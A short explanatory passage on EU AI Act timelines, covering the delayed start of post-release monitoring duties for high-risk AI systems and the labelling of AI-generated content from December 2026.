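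The European Union has gone further by making monitoring a legal duty, but the duty does not yet apply. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* lists monitoring after release among the AI Act's core obligations for high-risk systems. These obligations were due to take effect in August 2026. An amendment now in force moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For AI used as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

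The Act also began requiring labels on AI-generated content on 2 December 2026. If the labels survive editing and copying, they could help people who test AI-text detectors check whether a text was AI-generated, somewhat as an identity check tests a facial recognition match.
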